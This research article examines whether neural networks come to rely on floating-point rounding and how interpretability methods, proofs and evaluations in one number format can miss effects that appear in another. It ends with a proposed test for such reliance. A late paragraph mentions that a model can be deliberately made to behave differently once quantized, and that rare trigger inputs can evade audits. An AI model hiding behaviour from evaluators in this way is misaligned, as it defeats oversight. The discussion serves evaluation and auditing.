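The size of rounding errors is one reason to doubt it. To round a signal to whole numbers, as in the XOR network, a network has to add a constant large enough that neighbouring numbers in the format are 1 apart. A common optimiser, Adam, moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, so a bias that starts near zero would need a very long, consistent push to get there:

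| Format | Constant needed | Steps at a learning rate of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| float32 | 8,388,608 | about 8.4 billion |
| float16 | 1,024 | about 1 million |
| bfloat16 | 128 | 128,000 |

In float32 this is not feasible in practice. In bfloat16 it could happen within a real training run, and an activation can reach 128 sooner because it adds up many terms. Something would still have to push it in that direction, and the exact slopes do not favor creating a rounding step. Most networks also have ReLU or another activation function that backpropagation can use directly, so there is little need for a nonlinearity made from rounding.

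Variation between machines and runs also makes it harder for training to rely on rounding. If the order of addition changes, the last bits of a sum change too, and training can't adapt to an error that is different each time. This argument is weaker for rounding to a coarse storage format, because two machines that get slightly different float32 sums will usually round them to the same bfloat16 number. Training is therefore more likely to come to rely on a number format than on an order of addition, and that reliance would show up when somebody converts the model to another format.

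The limited evidence suggests that large effects of this kind are uncommon. Qi and colleagues took a small reasoning model published in bfloat16 and, before training it further, tested it in three formats. With answers of up to 8,000 tokens, it solved 22.6 per cent of AIME 2024 problems in bfloat16, 20.1 per cent in float16 and 22.3 per cent in float32. On an easier competition, the figures were 50.4, 50.6 and 51.5 per cent. If the model had depended heavily on bfloat16's rounding, float32 should have lowered its scores noticeably. These averages could still hide a dependence that affects only a few inputs.

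Some trends make reliance on rounding more likely. Eight-bit and four-bit formats have much larger rounding steps, and developers increasingly train in the same format that they deploy. Rounding is also becoming more repeatable. *Different Parallelism, Same Bits* (2026) presents a reinforcement-learning system whose training and inference engines produce identical bits at their usual speed. This removes a source of instability, but it also removes variation that would make weights less likely to adapt to one pattern of errors. If every training step and every deployment round in the same way, rounding becomes a fixed part of the function that training fits. Evolutionary methods that need less compute than today's would also remove the limitation of backpropagation.

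In a few architectures, rounding might let a network make distinctions that its exact version cannot. Some graph neural networks give identical features to certain nodes in exact arithmetic, so they can't tell these nodes apart. *Neural Injective Functions for Multisets, Measures and Graphs* (2023) notes that such features can come out slightly different on a computer. To guard against this, its experiment used float64 and treated differences below 10^-12 as zero. A network that instead amplified these differences could separate the nodes, although the experiment does not report one that did.

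The most likely form of reliance is a modest one, in which the weights of a low-precision network have adapted to its rounding and work somewhat less well without it. Backpropagation alone seems unlikely to produce an elaborate computation hidden in the rounding. The lack of documented cases is only weak evidence against the modest form, because few researchers have looked for it, and a developer who loses a little accuracy when converting a model could attribute the loss to many other causes.

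## What could interpretability tools and evaluations miss?

Interpretability researchers often rewrite a network in a form that is easier to study. The new form is equivalent in exact arithmetic but can round differently from the deployed network, so the analysis may miss the effects of rounding. Evaluations can also miss these effects when developers test a model in one number format and users run it in another. The effects seem small on average in ordinary 16-bit and 32-bit models, but four-bit formats can change a model considerably.

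### Calculations that assume exact arithmetic

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied small transformers that read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and return the largest. When a transformer's single attention head attends to a number, the model multiplies that number's vector by three matrices to get a score for each of the 64 possible answers. The researchers multiplied all the matrices together to get one 64 × 64 table. In all but about the first seven rows, the largest entry was on the diagonal, so the head copies the number it attends to.

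The deployed model multiplies by one matrix at a time and rounds after each step, and never uses this table. The layers that CROWN merges work the same way. The merged form of the float32 XOR network is 0.2(x + y), so someone who studied only that form would not find XOR.

Researchers also fold normalisation into the weights. A normalisation layer rescales a vector to a standard size, multiplies each entry by a learned constant and adds another. Let n be the rescaled vector, let s and c hold the constants, and let the next layer have weights W and biases b. Then

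W(s ⊙ n + c) + b = (W diag(s))n + (Wc + b)

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry and diag(s) is a matrix with s on its diagonal. The right-hand side removes the constants as a separate step, but the two sides round differently.

A third common calculation works out how much each layer or attention head of a transformer added to a score. This is possible because each layer adds its output to a running total, called the residual stream, and the final scores are nearly a linear function of that total. But if the software stores the total in bfloat16, rounding can erase a layer's addition. Bfloat16 numbers between 256 and 512 are 2 apart, so if one coordinate is 256 and two layers each add 0.9 in turn, the coordinate stays at 256, while the calculation still counts 0.9 from each layer.

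In float32 such losses are very small. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) used contributions to study how language models compensate when researchers disable some of their attention heads. GPT-2 XL normally favours the right answer by about 4.6 logits (the units of its raw scores), and the contributions added up with a discrepancy of no more than 0.004 logits. Gupta and colleagues attribute even this discrepancy to a folded normalisation bias. The figures are averages over many prompts in float32, so they do not show how well contributions add up in a 16-bit deployment or on an unusual input.

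### Gradients of a step function

Many explanation methods use gradients to estimate how much each input matters. For the step function (x + 2^23) − 2^23, such a method gives a slope of 1 everywhere, although moving x from 2.2 to 2.4 does not change the output in float32.

Integrated gradients is a widely used method of this kind. It compares an input x with a baseline x', often a black image, and gives input number i the attribution

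(x_i − x'_i) × the average slope for input i along the straight line from x' to x

In exact arithmetic the attributions add up to the change in the output. For the XOR network in float32 they do not:

| Baseline and input | Attribution to x | Attribution to y | Sum | Actual change in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) and (1, 0) | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 1 |
| (0, 0) and (1, 1) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 |

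The mismatch is a useful warning sign. Software estimates the average slope from a limited number of points, and the usual advice is to add points until the sum matches the actual change. Here, adding points will never make the two match, but a user could easily assume that the estimate still has too few.

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, removed the error in estimating a network's average slope along a line between two inputs. Their method, ExactLine, finds every point on the line where a ReLU switches on or off. Between neighbouring points the exact network is linear and its slope is constant, so the average can be computed without sampling. On three CIFAR-10 networks, they found that the usual estimates were wrong by 24 to 45 per cent on average.

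"Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks", which introduced ExactLine, judged that the algorithm's floating-point errors were small and unlikely to matter. That judgement concerns the positions of the points that ExactLine computes. It is reasonable for ordinary networks, but it doesn't cover a network that computes with rounding. The XOR network has no ReLUs, so ExactLine would treat the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) as one linear piece. The output is 0 at both ends, which implies 0 at the midpoint, but the float32 network returns 1 there.

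Methods that change something and rerun the network avoid this problem only if the rerun uses the same floating-point format as the deployed network. Changing the XOR network's input from (1, 0) to (1, 1) lowers the output in float32 but raises it in float64.

### Does rounding explain the special coordinates in transformers?

In large transformers, a few coordinates of the residual stream hold values up to 20 times as large as those in any other. This is surprising because every layer reads from and writes to the stream through a matrix. Rotating the stream's coordinates and adjusting the matrices to match would barely change the function the model computes in exact arithmetic, so no coordinate should be special.

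Neel Nanda and Alex Silverstein suggested that rounding might be the cause. Adding a small number to a large one loses digits, as in the example with 256 and 0.9, so a model might do better if it kept large and small features in separate coordinates. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, tested this hypothesis on a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 coordinates.

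Kurtosis measures how uneven the coordinates are. It is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. It is 3 for a normal distribution and higher when there are outliers. If no coordinate is special, the average kurtosis should be close to 3, but in the trained model it was far higher.

Elhage and colleagues replaced the normalisation layers with a version that treats all directions alike, and the outliers remained. They then applied random rotations to this trained model, which changed its rounding but not the function it would compute in exact arithmetic. The test loss, about 3.02 before the rotation, tended to rise slightly, but by far less than it differs between training runs with different random seeds.

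Rounding might still have mattered during training, so they trained two more models with rotations built in:

- One model used the same rotation wherever a layer read from or wrote to the stream. The kurtosis in the stream fell to almost exactly 3, but outliers appeared in the rotated coordinates in which the layers did their calculations.
- The other used a different rotation for every read and write. The kurtosis in the stream was again about 3, and only small traces of outliers remained inside the layers.

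Both models learned as well as the original. If separate coordinates had been important for precision, forcing the model to work in several unrelated sets of coordinates should have made it noticeably worse. Elhage and colleagues concluded that rounding was not the main cause and suspected the Adam optimiser, which rescales the update to each weight separately. They called their case strong but "not completely airtight".

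The rotation of the finished model is also evidence about whether ordinary networks rely on rounding. A model that depended heavily on its particular rounding errors should have lost much of its ability when those errors changed, and this one did not. However, the loss is an average, so it could hide a dependence on a few inputs. Differences between random seeds are also a lenient standard for comparing two versions of the same weights. The slight worsening may come from rounding the rotated weights, or from the model having adapted weakly to its original errors. Adding random errors of the same size would have helped to distinguish these two explanations.

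### A proof built on an interpretation

Gross and colleagues used their understanding of the small transformers to prove lower limits on accuracy. Their 151 models were right on 99.92 per cent of inputs on average. Checking all 16,777,216 inputs takes about 2^47 operations. A proof that uses the merged tables takes about 2^25 operations and guarantees an average accuracy of 95.31 per cent, and shorter proofs guarantee less.

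The theorem is about real numbers, but the program that calculates the guaranteed accuracy b runs in floating point, and so does the model. Gross and colleagues state which two limits are missing. One, ε, would bound the rounding error in b. The other, ε', would bound the difference in accuracy between the exact network and the deployed one. With both, the proof would give

accuracy of the deployed network ≥ b − ε − ε'

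They leave the gap to future work and expect existing formal methods to close it. Finding ε' requires an upper bound on the number of inputs whose margin is smaller than the rounding error. Each changed answer lowers accuracy by only 0.000006 percentage points. Murray's error bounds are a possible starting point, but they do not yet cover the exponentials in attention. Checking every input avoids the problem if the check runs the model exactly as users will.

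Gross and colleagues replaced each of four matrices with a simple approximation and assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way. This made the guarantee useless even without rounding, although the real error was small. Worst-case rounding bounds grow through a network in much the same way.

### Do explanations survive a change of precision?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that describes a model's internal activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers try to work out what each feature represents. *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (Duan, 2026) tested whether features found in a 16-bit model still describe the model after its weights are rounded to fewer bits.

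Duan kept the autoencoder and the text fixed and rounded only the weights. A feature survived if its activations before and after rounding had a correlation above 0.9. Comparing the 16-bit model with itself gave a correlation of exactly 1, so the measurement added no differences of its own. The table also gives the change in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text:

| Bits per weight | Pythia-70M: perplexity | Pythia-70M: features surviving | Gemma-2-2B: perplexity | Gemma-2-2B: features surviving |
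|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +1.0% | 98.3% | +2.6% | 99.1% |
| 7 | +2.3% | 86.3% | −5.6% | 81.3% |
| 6 | +14.7% | 62.4% | +4.0% | 51.3% |
| 5 | +71.2% | 38.0% | +17.7% | 27.7% |
| 4 | +371.1% | 14.5% | +46.1% | 12.4% |

Duan's main conclusion is that perplexity can miss damage to features, because Gemma's perplexity improved at seven bits while 18.7 per cent of its features fell below the threshold. This result may be unreliable, because Duan's unrounded Gemma had a perplexity of 459, or 46 with a better procedure. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (Sathyanarayanan and Xu, 2026) reports 8.73 for the same model on the same collection of text. Sathyanarayanan and Xu put a beginning-of-text token before every passage, and omitting this token might explain Duan's high figures. If so, the model was not working normally, and the feature measurements may be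 affected too. Pythia also lost features gradually, but its perplexity got worse at every step.

Most of the features that failed at six bits still had a correlation above 0.5, so rounding had degraded but not destroyed them. Features with weak activations were the most vulnerable. Deleting small weights until perplexity rose about as much as it had under rounding damaged largely the same features. These features therefore seem to be sensitive to any disturbance, and there is no sign that they depended on the original rounding.

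*Same Predictions, Different Reasons* (Rabbi, Farabe and Rahman, 2026) compared explanations for five image classifiers in float32 and with eight-bit and four-bit weights. One of its methods, LIME, alters parts of an image at random and fits a simple model to the changes in the output. For DenseNet161, LIME's maps of important regions correlated with the float32 maps at 0.99 for eight-bit weights and 0.98 for four-bit weights. For EfficientNet-B0, the correlations were 0.23 and 0.11.

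Rabbi and colleagues conclude that quantization can greatly change how a model reaches its decisions, but their other measurements make this less certain. They removed or restored image regions in the order of importance given by the explanation maps and recorded the classifier's confidence. By this test, the maps for EfficientNet-B0 were about as good after quantization as before, so several quite different maps may describe the same classifier equally well. LIME's results also vary randomly between runs, and they do not report how much two runs on one unchanged network differ.

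Evidence from language models is also mixed. *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026) asked models which parts of an input had mattered for their answers. Quantization made these reports less faithful on average in every model, especially the smaller ones. By contrast, Gupta and colleagues cite *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) as finding that four-bit and eight-bit versions had about as many inactive neurons as the original.

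Duan and Gupta and colleagues only simulated quantization. They rounded the weights, converted them back to a wider format and ran the model in that format. Their results therefore include the effects of rounding the weights but not the effects of low-precision arithmetic on the user's hardware.

The precision of the interpretability tool itself matters less. Goodfire, an interpretability company, found that sparse autoencoders with bfloat16 weights were as accurate as float32 ones. The one exception was that storing the optimiser's running averages in eight bits or fewer during training raised the error by a factor of 23 to 66, unless the software rounded them up or down at random.

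### Evaluating one format and deploying another

Sathyanarayanan and Xu measured what users may lose when a service rounds a model's activations to four bits. Their questions came from TriviaQA and NQ-Open, two tests of factual knowledge that the models had to answer from memory. The table shows the best settings they found for ordinary four-bit rounding, before and after quantization:

| Model | Perplexity | TriviaQA (% correct) | NQ-Open (% correct) |
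|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.81 → 8.36 | 56.2 → 50.3 | 21.5 → 18.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 9.39 → 10.86 | 35.5 → 29.6 | 14.4 → 11.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 7.90 → 8.67 | 47.3 → 41.1 | 22.4 → 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.73 → 9.27 | 53.4 → 45.9 | 18.0 → 16.0 |

Perplexity ranked the settings well but understated the loss. A developer who accepted a 7 per cent rise in Llama's perplexity would also have accepted a 10 per cent fall in its TriviaQA score.

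Four-bit quantization affected rare facts most. Of the questions each model could originally answer, its four-bit version lost 43 to 51 per cent of those that none of the other three models could answer. It lost only 6 to 9 per cent of those that all three could answer, except for the smallest model, which lost 19 per cent. Testing a model on common questions is therefore a poor way to find out what quantization has removed.

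Four-bit rounding also removed knowledge. Out of 2,000 questions, each model lost between 139 and 164 correct answers and gained only 44 to 58. When Du and colleagues compared bfloat16 with float16, gains and losses nearly cancelled, so switching between 16-bit formats mostly changed which questions were answered correctly.

All of these results used a rotation like the one in the privileged-basis experiment. Four-bit rounding usually bases its step size on the largest value in a vector, so one outlier makes the steps too coarse for the other values. Rotating the vector first spreads the outlier across many coordinates. Without a rotation, perplexity rose to 142 in Llama-3.2-3B and 35,162 in Qwen3-1.7B. Elhage and colleagues found that such a rotation hardly mattered at ordinary precision, but a four-bit model can fail without one.

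Tests on small models may not carry over to large ones. Gupta and colleagues disabled the attention heads that models use to retrieve a name from a sentence, which removed 0.5 logits of support for the right answer. The rest of the network made up for the whole loss in a model with 410 million parameters, but 0.38 logits of the loss remained in one with 12 billion. Rounding the heads' weights to four bits gave the same trend. The experiment covers one narrow skill, but it is a reason not to assume that larger models tolerate quantization better.

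These measurements of capability do not show whether a quantized model refuses the same harmful requests as the original, and Duan leaves open whether damaged features affect safety audits. Someone who controls the weights can also deliberately make a model behave differently after quantization. An evaluation is therefore direct evidence only about the version the evaluator ran, so a developer who offers several formats needs to test each one.

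### A test for reliance on rounding

Testing whether a network relies on rounding takes four kinds of run on the same inputs:

- **Deployed:** the usual format and order of operations.
- **Higher precision:** the same stored weights, with all calculations in float32 or float64.
- **Shuffled:** the deployed format, with several random orders of addition.
- **Random signs:** errors as large as the real ones but in random directions. If an operation's exact result is v and the rounded one is r, the program passes on either r or 2v − r, with equal probability.

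The XOR network shows how this works. Count any output above 0.5 as a 1:

| Run | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Higher precision | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2 |
| Shuffled, with the bias added early | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| All errors reversed | 0 | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |

For the input (1, 0), for example, rounding changes 0.4 to 0, an error of −0.4. Reversing the sign of the error gives 0.8 instead, and the output becomes 1 − 2 × 0.8 = −0.6. If the errors have random signs, the network always gets (0, 0) right and gets each of the other three inputs right half the time, so it averages 2.5 out of 4. The network depends on its particular rounding errors, since it does worse both without them and with different errors of the same size.

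When a test replaces rounding errors with random noise, it is important to keep the size of each individual error. Sathyanarayanan and Xu rounded the activations of Llama-3.2-3B to four bits, and the model lost 227 of the 777 questions it had answered correctly. It lost 242 when the errors kept their original sizes but had random signs, and 506 with Gaussian noise of matching power. The Gaussian noise did more harm because it spread its power differently. Without the random-sign test, the model might have seemed to have adapted to its real rounding errors.

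For a realistic network, suppose the deployed version gets 9,200 of 10,000 test inputs right. The other runs could then give several patterns:

| Higher precision | Random signs | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 9,203 | 9,199 | Rounding hardly matters on these inputs |
| 9,300 | 9,202 | Rounding does harm, but only as noise |
| 9,300 | 9,280 | The real errors are more harmful than noise |
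| 9,100 | 9,198 | Some noise helps, whatever its direction |
| 9,100 | 9,090 | The network relies on its particular errors |

Evaluators should compare the runs input by input to judge whether a difference in accuracy is due to chance. If 200 inputs are correct only in the deployed run and 100 are correct only in the higher-precision run, the net difference is 100. If each of these 300 inputs were equally likely to go either way, the net difference would typically be about 17, the square root of 300.

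If a network relied on rounding errors, it would have to perform better with them than at higher precision. A difference between the effects of real and random errors does not by itself show such reliance. When Sathyanarayanan and Xu rounded the activations at one point in several models to three bits, the models kept 0.1 per cent of their accuracy at copying earlier text. When the errors were given random signs, the models kept about 70 per cent. The real errors did more damage because rounding turned many small values into zero at once, which deleted part of the signal.

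If any noise helps a model, that would also not count as dependence on rounding. The model might have learned to work with some noise, for instance because its training added noise on purpose.

If a network shows reliance on rounding, the shuffled runs can help identify the cause. Scores that stay near 9,200 suggest that the network relies on the number format, while lower scores suggest that it relies on the order of addition. Neither result would prove that the network contains an elaborate hidden computation, because its weights may have settled at values that suit the rounding, as one would expect after quantization-aware training.

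The test's shuffling covers only a sample of the possible orders. For language models, the test should compare token probabilities across runs on a fixed text, because one changed token leads to a different continuation. The runs must also start from the stored weights, because the weights before quantization define a different function.

Rounding effects that appear only on rare inputs are the hardest to test for. If rounding changes the behaviour on one input in a million, a test on 10,000 random inputs has about a 1 per cent chance of including such an input. An adversary can make these inputs even rarer. A certificate that covers the network's own rounding can rule out these effects within the region it certifies, but such certificates exist only for networks far smaller than a language model.
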